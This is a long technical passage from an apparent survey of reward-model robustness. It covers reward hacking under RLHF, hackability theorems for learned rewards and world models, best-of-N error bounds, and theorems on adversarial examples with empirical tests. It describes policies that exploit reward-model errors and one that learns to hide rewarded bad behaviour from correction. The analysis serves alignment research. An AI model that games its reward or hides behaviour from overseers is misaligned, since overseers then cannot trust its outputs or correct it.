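The pessimistic scorer of the first section, which gives every unchecked answer the lowest score, can have a guarantee of the right kind, but only because it doesn't generalise. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest seeking guarantees on a network's internal representation of a text, where distance might reflect differences in meaning better than the number of edits does. Such guarantees would depend on the representation capturing meaning correctly, which is much of what is in doubt.

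### Whether the reward model has to be robust at all

Critics of FAR.AI's 2023 article replied that it sets too high a standard for reward models. In their view, a reward model is only a tool for getting a good policy, so it only has to be right about the answers the current policy gives. If the policy starts to exploit an error, the exploit shows up in its outputs, people mark it down, and the reward model learns from the correction. Each batch of human feedback makes it safe to optimise the policy a bit further. Any other flaws in the reward model, however many, do no harm if the policy never produces the answers that would expose them.

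This requires feedback "often enough", and the formula for the best policy gives a rough idea of what that means. Suppose that a flawed answer starts with a probability of one in a million and scores $L$ points more than all the others, which score the same. If we treat further training as a gradual fall in $\beta$, the odds of the flawed answer grow as $e^{L/\beta}$. After growing about 10,000-fold, the answer makes up 1% of outputs, and a sample of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of containing it. The odds then have to grow only another 100-fold before it makes up half. On a logarithmic scale, which suits exponential growth, people have the last third of the process to notice and correct the flaw.

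That is a reasonable margin, and it supports the critics. But the margin is inversely proportional to $L$. For a lead of 26 points, as in the gibberish study, it is less than a sixth of the margin for a lead of 4.

Defenders of the article accepted much of the reply but doubted that people could supply new judgements quickly enough to stay ahead of the exploits. They also expected that teaching a policy abilities beyond those of its starting model would take far more training than today's fine-tuning. The number of judgements needed depends on how well each correction generalises. People can keep up if one correction removes a whole family of exploits. If most exploits need their own correction, the number could grow exponentially, and the developers might as well drop the reward model and have people grade the policy directly. The results above fall between these cases, since training against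 one kind of edit helped against some others but hardly at all against plausible-word swaps.

The two sides also disagreed about how much harm a temporary exploit does. The critics thought it would only waste some training, and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix it. The defenders worried that even briefly rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen some part of the policy, and that later corrections would teach the policy to hide it instead of removing it. One of their suggestions was to train the policy, collect human feedback on the result, roll the policy back, and repeat with the improved reward model until people approve of the outcome. The policy kept at the end would then never have been rewarded for the exploits people caught, but this method would require many more human judgements.

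The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the premise on different grounds in essays published in 2022. An agent whose goal is to find plans that a grader will score highly is looking for the grader's mistakes, so the grader has to withstand every plan the agent can think of. Turner argued that developers should not build such an agent. He compared a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants its mother to judge that it is working hard. Only the second child gains by fooling her, while the first may have a flawed idea of hard work but has no motive to look for cases where that idea goes wrong. On this view, developers use reward to shape what an agent cares about, and an imperfect reward can be good enough for that purpose.

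The argument is persuasive about how a finished agent would plan, but less reassuring about training, which favours whatever scores well regardless of the policy's goals. The policy described in the previous section did not need to aim for a high score to collapse into empty opening phrases. The argument also doesn't help a developer who has a policy write 16 drafts and publishes the one the reward model scores highest, because the developer has built the search for high scores into the system.

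## A theorem that imperfect rewards misrank some policies

Attacks on particular reward models cannot show that every reward model must have flaws, but a theorem could. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved one that covers imperfect reward functions in general, whether people wrote them or a network learned them. The theorem doesn't depend on distances between inputs, so it applies to scores for text as well as images. However, its conclusion is much weaker than the top-score claim.

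### The definitions and the theorem

The theorem compares policies, not single outputs. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ collects, and $J_2(\pi)$ the average proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

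Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A reward function is *trivial* on the set if all the policies collect the same amount of it, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order. A proxy cannot reverse a pair if it is trivial or if it is equivalent to the true reward.

By Theorem 1, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the whole set are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. So a proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, unless it values all the policies equally or orders them exactly as the true reward does.

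The set of all policies contains an open set, as do the set of policies that score within some fixed margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies if we ignore poor or highly random policies.

### Why it holds

The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps discounted. Then

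$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, these visit counts are simply the probabilities of the answers.

We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because the sum is linear, the policies with a given true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do the policies with a given proxy reward. The open set contains a point with room to move in every direction. If the two surfaces through this point cross at an angle, a wedge between them contains policies with a higher true reward and a lower proxy reward than the policy at the point. Each policy in the wedge forms a reversed pair with the policy at the point.

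The wedge disappears only if the two surfaces coincide. The proxy then either rises wherever the true reward rises, which makes the two equivalent, or falls wherever the true reward rises, which reverses the ranking of every pair of policies whose true rewards differ. Linearity extends the conclusion from the neighbourhood of one point to the whole set.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the policies that a particular language model can represent, because they contain no open set. A network with 8 billion parameters can reach at most an 8-billion-dimensional surface in a space with around $10^{470}$ dimensions, one for each possible answer of 100 tokens. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow unhackable proxies and sometimes don't. This gap in the theorem offers little reassurance, because some small change to the parameters raises one reward and lowers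 the other unless the true and proxy rewards have gradients in exactly the same direction. Such exact agreement is extremely unlikely across billions of parameters.

### A harmless reversal

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy gives them 1, 0.4 and 0.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 1 |
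| Always the second action | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The first action 45% of the time, the third 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always the third action | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly and has the right optimum. The pair is still hackable, because the proxy ranks the mixture above "always the second action" even though the mixture is worse by 0.05.

No reversal in this example can lower the true reward by as much as 0.1, because the proxy's only error is to undervalue the second action by 0.1. If the rewards for the first and third actions stay at 1 and 0, the proxy is unhackable only if it gives the second action exactly 0.5. Even 0.499 would fail. For a single choice like this one, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it equals a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the condition "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies*.

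Training may also never make the bad switch. In the first section's formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, weakening the penalty means raising $1/\beta$, and the true reward then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,J_1(\pi^*)}{d(1/\beta)} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi^*}(R_1, R_2),$$

the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. This covariance cannot be negative when the proxy ranks the actions correctly. Whatever the starting policy, weakening the penalty then never makes the best policy worse.

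A less orderly training process could still jump from the second action to the mixture. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path training takes, because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and can change a policy's behaviour suddenly. This reasonably motivates a strict definition, but it means a pair counts as hackable even if no actual training run would make the switch.

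### What hackability implies

A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of at least one pair of policies, by any margin. This doesn't imply an adversarial input or a harmful optimum, and the three-action proxy has neither. An adversarial input does imply hackability, because if a bad answer outscores the best good one, then always giving the bad answer outscores always giving the good one, which reverses the true ranking of those two policies.

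The pessimistic scorer from the first section is also hackable. It ranks "always answer C", with a true value of 2, above "always answer B", with a true value of 8. This reversal is large, but it doesn't harm a policy that maximises the score, because that policy still picks A.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats low scores for good behaviour the same as high scores for bad behaviour, though the low scores usually matter less. For example, they say it does little harm if a proxy undervalues solving climate change when the agent is learning to wash dishes, because the agent is unlikely to solve it. But they note that low scores for simple good behaviour can do harm. Training might pass through that behaviour early, while the true reward is still rising, and lead developers to trust a proxy that later lowers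 the true reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that most examples in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous. Their method uses human comparisons to learn a correction to a handwritten proxy reward. When the proxy misorders a pair, the method therefore favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's. On reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

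Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable is convincing, since nobody expects a learned reward to order every policy perfectly. It doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimised, because the three-action proxy is hackable and a developer could still safely optimise it fully. Skalse and colleagues also advise treating a learned reward as a means of finding a policy, then validating that policy before deployment. This advice doesn't depend on their claim about safety.

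### When only finitely many policies are available

The result changes if the set of policies is finite, for example because each policy must be deterministic. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never reverses the true ranking of any two of the eight combinations, because the missing kitchen reward can at most cancel out the reward for one other room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

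If the robot can randomise, even the first proxy fails. It gives a score of 0.5 to cleaning the attic half of the time and 0 to always cleaning the kitchen, but the kitchen policy is worth twice as much.

Theorem 2 generalises the good case. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that meets a mild condition, some proxy is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial reward functions. Every strict ranking must reverse along the way, and each becomes a tie before it reverses. The reward function at the first tie serves as the proxy, because it ties policies that the true reward ranks strictly but does not reverse any ranking.

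The theorem originally required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies choose the first of two actions 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. Any reward function ranks them in that order, ranks them in reverse or makes all three equal, so one that ties any two of them ties all three and is trivial. The correction is minor, since the visit counts of larger sets of policies rarely all lie on one line.

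Theorem 2 shows that a safe imperfect proxy exists, but not that training would produce one. For deterministic answers to a single prompt, an unhackable proxy is one that never scores a worse answer above a better one, and a learned model is very unlikely to meet that condition.

### Learned models of the world

A system with a perfect reward function can also plan badly if it wrongly predicts the results of its actions. A world model is a network trained to make these predictions, and a planner can use it to estimate a policy's value without trying it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation the way Skalse and colleagues define hacking. A world model is exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another under the model but a lower value under the real dynamics. The paper proves that on any set of policies containing an open set, every non-trivial world model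 that isn't equivalent to the real dynamics is exploitable.

The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't carry over directly, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. One wrong prediction changes how often the policy reaches every later situation. The new proof compares gradients instead. If the real and predicted values have gradients in different directions at some policy, a small step raises one value and lowers the other. Both values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients agree throughout an open set, they agree everywhere, and the two models must then be equivalent. This argument also works for rewards, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

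Theorem 2 has no such counterpart, even with the corrected condition. The paper's counterexample has two situations and three policies. One policy collects a reward of 1 at every step, one collects nothing, and one collects 1 in only one of the two situations. Every possible world model ranks the three policies in the same order, so the guarantee fails because no non-equivalent world model exists. This failure is harmless because no model can mislead a planner about the order. The paper's statement that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" therefore sounds more worrying than the counterexample warrants.

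The paper also derives a positive result by tolerating small reversals. Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1, and a reversal counts only if both the real and the predicted values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next situation, for any situation and action. No reversal of that size can occur as long as the planning horizon, in effective number of steps, is at most

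$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the maximum reward for a single step, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold. The formula cannot be improved for the worst case, but typical cases can be milder. For two exploitable models at a horizon of 10 steps, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the formula's upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

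### How much a low average error guarantees

The safe horizon requires a limit on the model's error in every situation, but developers of reward models know, at best, the average error on typical answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what this average can guarantee. They define the error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ of a reward model $\hat r$ by

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big],$$

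where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. An answer with probability $p$ and an error of $e$ adds only $pe^2$ to this average. With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model can therefore be wrong by a full point about an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

The damage depends on how much a policy concentrates on such rare answers. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this by

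$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is 1 for the starting model and 10,000 for a policy that always gives the 1-in-10,000 answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average score of any policy differs from its true average by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. A low test error therefore does limit the damage, provided that the policy stays close to the starting model.

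Huang, Block and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss. Take any method of choosing answers using the starting model and the reward model, and any $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible value. Some combination of true reward and reward model, with the given average error, makes the method fall short of a policy with $C(\pi) \leq C$ by at least $\frac{1}{4}\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$. With an error of 0.01 and $C = 10{,}000$, the shortfall is at least a quarter of the scale. This is a worst case, and other reward models with the same error may cause a smaller loss.

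These bounds apply to the developer in the previous section, who publishes the highest-scoring of $N$ drafts. This method makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as before, so $C$ is at most $N$. With 16 drafts, the average score is therefore off by at most four times $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the loss can grow roughly as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}$, even though the chosen draft scores at least as well as a fresh one in $N/(N+1)$ of cases, or 94% for 16 drafts. Huang, Block and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as $N$ increased. They propose a method that penalises a high $C(\pi)$, and prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate as $N$ grows.

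Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar idea to give a less strict definition of hacking. They require only that the proxy and true rewards be positively correlated under a starting policy, and they count it as hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that policy's level. The three-action proxy passes this test when the starting policy picks each action a third of the time, because the correlation is 0.99 and fully optimising the proxy leads to the best action.

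Other proxies fail this test. Laidlaw and colleagues studied proxies for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. All four correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising them without restriction made the true reward worse than under the starting policy. Penalising drift from that policy, measured in a similar way to $C(\pi)$, allowed the true reward to improve. They also prove a lower bound on this improvement, and a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

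None of these guarantees rules out gibberish that scores highly. If a policy always produces one text with a starting probability of $10^{-114}$, the bound allows an error $10^{57}$ times the average error.

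## A theorem that most images have an adversarial neighbour

Unlike the theorem on imperfect rewards, several theorems from 2018 are mainly about distance. They are the strongest mathematical support for the nearness claim, that almost every ordinary input has a wrongly scored input close to it. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves the best known of them. It covers every possible image classifier, but it requires the pictures in a class to be spread widely over the space of all possible pictures.

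Earlier that year, Justin Gilmer and colleagues had proved a similar result for artificial data on two concentric spheres, and Alhussein Fawzi and two co-authors had proved one for images that a smooth function generates from random noise.

### Why half of a sphere is close to nearly all of it

On an ordinary globe, about 45% of the surface lies more than 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) south of the equator. In high dimensions almost none of it does, because nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions has $n$ coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and on a sphere in that many dimensions the typical height is only 0.018.

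More precisely, the northern half and the points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, measured along the surface, together make up at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere. With $n = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this leaves out about 1 point in 7 million.

The half sphere is also the worst case. By the isoperimetric inequality, if a set covers at least half of the sphere, the region within $\varepsilon$ of it is at least as large as the region within $\varepsilon$ of a half sphere. This holds whether the set is one piece or many scattered fragments. It is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that holds a sizeable share of the probability.

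### The theorem on the sphere

Suppose a classifier gives every point on the sphere one of several labels. Choose a class $c$ whose label covers at most half of the sphere. Such a class always exists, because two labels cannot both cover more than half. Let $V$ be the ratio of the peak density of the class's members to the density they would have if spread evenly over the sphere. The proof has four steps.

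1. The points that the classifier does not label $c$ cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a share $\delta = \sqrt{\pi/8}\,e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere lies in that set or within $\varepsilon$ of it.
3. Call a member of the class safe if it has the label $c$ and so does every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. All safe points lie in the remaining share $\delta$.
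4. Since the class is nowhere more than $V$ times as dense as an even spread, a random member of it is safe with a probability of at most $V\delta$.

A random member of the class is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - V\delta$. For $V = 1{,}000$, $n = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 99.99%.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a lookup table and a person. It even applies to a perfect classifier, because Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition from the first section, which compares the nearby point's label with the class of the original point. For a perfect classifier, the theorem therefore describes the classes rather than any mistake, and means that nearly every member of one class is right next to a point that belongs to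 another class. Under the error-region definition, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a perfect classifier has adversarial inputs.

### The theorem for images

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image with $n$ values is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. The cube has no simple worst-case shape like the half sphere. Shafahi and colleagues therefore start with normally distributed points, for which the worst case is known, and replace each coordinate with its percentile. This spreads the points evenly over the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.5, so points that were close stay close.

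Let $U$ be the peak density of class $c$, where $U = 1$ means an even spread over the whole cube. If the label $c$ covers at most half of the cube, a random member of the class has the wrong label, or has an adversarial example within the Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Equation 5 of the original paper gives this bound with $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a misprint and that the proof gives $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$. The printed bound is false. If the boundary between two labels cuts the 3,072-dimensional cube in half at right angles to its main diagonal, about 10 in every 100 million points lie on a given side and more than 1.5 from the boundary, but the printed bound allows fewer than 8.

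For an image with 3,072 values, $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the correct bound is 0.993 (the misprint gives 0.9997). A distance of 1 is small compared with the cube's diagonal of 55.4. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by less than 5 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The allowed distance doesn't depend on $n$, while the diagonal grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the distance is a smaller fraction of the diagonal for larger images.

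But a class with $U = 1$ is spread evenly over all possible pictures, nearly all of which look like television static. Suppose instead that each value in the class stays within one half of its range. This is a mild restriction for any single value, but the class now fills only $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, so $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$. The bound is then below zero until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26.0 (18.4 with the misprint). A change of that size can move every value by 47% of its range, and a change of at most 27.7 can turn any image into plain grey. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that a small adversarial perturbation exists.

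Shafahi and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee, that at least one image in the class has an adversarial neighbour. It begins to hold at about the same distance as the stronger one for the same class.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Much of the research on attacks limits the largest change to any one value, often to 8/255. If $U = 1$ and a label covers half of the cube, half of the class has the wrong label before any attack. Allowing changes of 8/255 raises the share guaranteed to be mislabelled or to have a mislabelled neighbour only from 50% to 53%. A better proof could not raise this figure much, because some ways of dividing the cube come close to it. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for attacks that change only a few pixels, which resembles the theorems that apply to text.

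### Whether more pixels make the problem worse

Shafahi and colleagues did not claim that real images meet the condition on $U$. To test the role of dimension, they enlarged images from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by $b^2$ without adding information.

Enlarging the digits provably makes no fundamental difference. If every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of size $\varepsilon$ with some probability, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of size $b\varepsilon$ with at least that probability, and vice versa. The enlarged digits are $b$ times as far apart, so the attack is as hard as before. In the bound, the peak density grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

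Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the change needed to fool a network doubled when the image's width doubled, as the proof predicts. The ordinary networks' extra weakness therefore came from their training. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that this is because photographs vary in more ways than digits do, which spreads out their classes and lowers $U$.

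"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" lists several other ways to escape the theorem. A classifier could answer "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker could then push ordinary images into that region. Adversarial examples could also be too computationally hard to find. The paper calls the question in its title "ill-posed" because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured.

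### A theorem that starts from the classifier's errors

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove a more general result in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They use the error-region definition, so their adversarial examples are real mistakes, but they have to assume that the classifier already makes some mistakes. They also replace the condition on $U$ with the assumption that the data themselves are concentrated.

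The concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of the data that can lie more than $b$ away from a set holding at least half of the data. If a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, then more than half of the data lie within $b_1$ of an error.

The proof is by contradiction. If at most half of the data lay within $b_1$ of an error, at least half would lie farther away. By the definition of $\alpha$, all but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the data would then lie within $b_1$ of these farther points. The errors make up a larger share than $\alpha(b_1)$, so at least one error would lie within $b_1$ of a farther point, which is a contradiction. More than half of the data therefore lie within $b_1$ of an error. Applying concentration again to these points shows that all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of the data lie within $b_1 + b_2$ of an error.

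If data is spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional sphere and a classifier has an error rate of 1%, then 99% of points lie within about 0.10 of an error, while two random points are typically about 1.57 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion increases the first distance only to about 0.17, so better accuracy hardly helps. This would be a problem for reward models, which are almost certain to make some errors, as the first section argued.

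The argument works for any concentrated space, including the sphere, the cube and normally distributed data. It also works when distance is measured by the number of changed symbols, under conditions that matter for text. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

### Measuring concentration in real images

A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers took up that question in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). In a concentrated data set, every region that holds 1% of the images lies close to nearly all the other images. A single region with few other images close to it is therefore enough to show that a data set is not concentrated, and the group searched for such regions in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

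When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel value, they found the images in the densest parts of the data, covered them with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. This puts all the errors among unusual images, far from typical ones. When the limit was on Euclidean distance, they built the error region out of balls. At each step, they added the ball that brought the fewest new images close to an error. They then compared the regions with leading robust classifiers of the time.

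| Data and size of change | Images in the error region | Images in or near the region | Trained classifier, ordinary error | Trained classifier, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each value by up to 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

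In the second row, only 2.12% of the digits were measured to be in or within 1.5 of a region holding 1.08% of them. If the digits were spread evenly over the cube, the inequality behind the cube bound implies that at least 93% would be within 1.5 of any region that size. On CIFAR-10, only 5.83% of the images were in or within a Euclidean distance of 0.49 of a region holding 5.14%, whereas an even spread would give at least 34%.

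The first row is less encouraging. MNIST pixel values can change by up to 30% of their range here, and the trained classifier was already fairly close to the best region the search found. The search may have missed a better region, so 8.28% is not a proven limit. The gap between the classifier and the best region found is much wider on CIFAR-10, and Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration cannot account for it.

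These measurements show that a robust pattern of errors exists, but not that anyone can train a classifier to have it. The search could place the errors anywhere. A network's errors depend on its training, and they may lie close to typical images even though the geometry doesn't require it.

### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the problem from the other side and ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Their answer is that at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be localised, though with a looser limit on how much probability may lie outside the regions. (Pal and colleagues call such classes "concentrated". This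 is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so "localised", the term that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer, is clearer.)

This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 leaves 97% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about 4 parts in 100 trillion in 3,072 dimensions. Points that are safe from changes of size $\varepsilon$ are at least $\varepsilon$ from the edge of the region with the right label, so if most of a class is safe, most of it must fit into a tiny volume.

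Pal and colleagues reason backwards from the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. The theorem applies to any classifier, including a person, yet people recognise photographs very reliably even after small changes to the pixels. Pal and colleagues infer that the classes in natural images are probably localised. The argument is fairly convincing, but it relies on the robustness of human vision, which is good but not perfect.

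Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localised in well-separated regions. Localisation alone isn't enough, since all the classes could occupy the same tiny region. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share $\delta$ of its probability, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its probability lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier gives the right label, under any change of size up to $\varepsilon$, for all but a share $\delta + \gamma$ of the data. The basic idea is to label everything within $\varepsilon$ of each region with that region's class.

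They also give an example on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point $P$, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The first class is infinitely dense at $P$, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee. A classifier with its boundary at a distance of 0.1 from $P$ works well. Changes of up to 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across the boundary and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second, because nearly all of it is far away. The two classes touch, so a classifier can sometimes be robust even without a gap between them.

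It is harder to establish whether real images are well separated. Pal and colleagues argue that they probably are, because a small change to a photograph of a dog doesn't produce a photograph of a cat. But the regions may have very complicated shapes, and a network that classifies ordinary photographs well may still get the edges of those regions wrong. Pal and colleagues' theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method of finding one.

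### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation and vulnerability on real images in June 2026. Enlarging digits by copying pixels adds no detail, so they started with large pictures and shrank them. They used VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (photographs of 30 kinds of food) and ResynthDB (pictures from 10 image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

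To measure localisation, they estimated the volume of the smallest box that holds all the pictures in a class and has its sides aligned to the directions in which the class varies most. The first two columns of results below give the side length of a cube with the average volume, on a scale where the cube of all possible pictures has a side of 1.

To measure vulnerability, they trained four kinds of network at each of four resolutions. Each kind had an undefended version and three versions defended by adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising, for a total of 64 networks per data set and 192 in all. An attack then changed each correctly classified picture step by step until the network misclassified it. The remaining columns show the change that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of these pictures, first as the mean squared change per value, in millionths, and then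 as a Euclidean distance.

| Data | Side of equivalent cube, 32×32 | Side, 96×96 | Change per value, 64×64 | Change per value, 400×400 | Distance, 64×64 | Distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.45 | 0.05 | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 315 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.28 | 0.07 | 71 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The classes are strongly localised, and increasingly so at higher resolutions. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, they are more localised than the class above in which each value stays within half of its range. At 64 by 64, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would guarantee adversarial neighbours only once the mean squared change per value reached about 0.5 to 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. Actual attacks needed a mean squared change 900 to 9,000 times smaller.

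The volume estimates are rough. The method needs more pictures than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred or thousand originals. Pictures of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and when the number of pictures is so close to the number of dimensions, the estimated box is too small. For independent and evenly spread data, this bias would reduce the side of the equivalent cube by about a third. The measured sides fell by 76% to 88%, so the trend is probably real, although the pictures were not independent and the bias could be larger for them.

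Attacks still became easier when measured by the change per value, which fell by a factor of 6 to 22, but the Euclidean distance rose because a larger picture has more values to change. If $U$ stayed bounded, as the theorem requires for a useful guarantee, the guaranteed distance would be the same at every resolution, and the change per value would fall 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. If the extra pixels only copied their neighbours, as in the enlarged digits, the change per value would not need to fall at all. The results for real pictures were between these two cases.

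Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also considered attacks that force one particular wrong label. This is closer to the problem with reward models, where a harmful error has to be a high score, not just a wrong one. They prove that if the chosen label covers at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, reaching it takes an extra distance of at most about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$. For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, this bound is 1.5. In the experiments at 400 by 400 pixels, forcing a given label took on average 1.5 to 2 times the distance of an attack that accepted any wrong label. But for a label that covers only a $2^{-3072}$ share, the bound is again 26. If a reward model gives top scores to only a tiny share of all inputs, the theorem gives no reason to expect one of them near an ordinary input, even where the data meet its other conditions.

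The rise in vulnerability with resolution does not seem inevitable either. A classifier could first average a large picture down to 64 by 64 pixels and then use the network trained at that size. Averaging over equal blocks never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a mean squared change as fooling the small network. Shafahi and colleagues used the same argument for the enlarged digits. The 2026 study shrank its pictures by a slightly different method, so the match is not exact. The classifier would lose some accuracy, since the larger networks generally did better on unaltered pictures. But it would be more robust than the networks trained directly on large pictures, which suggests that their extra vulnerability comes from the networks or their training.

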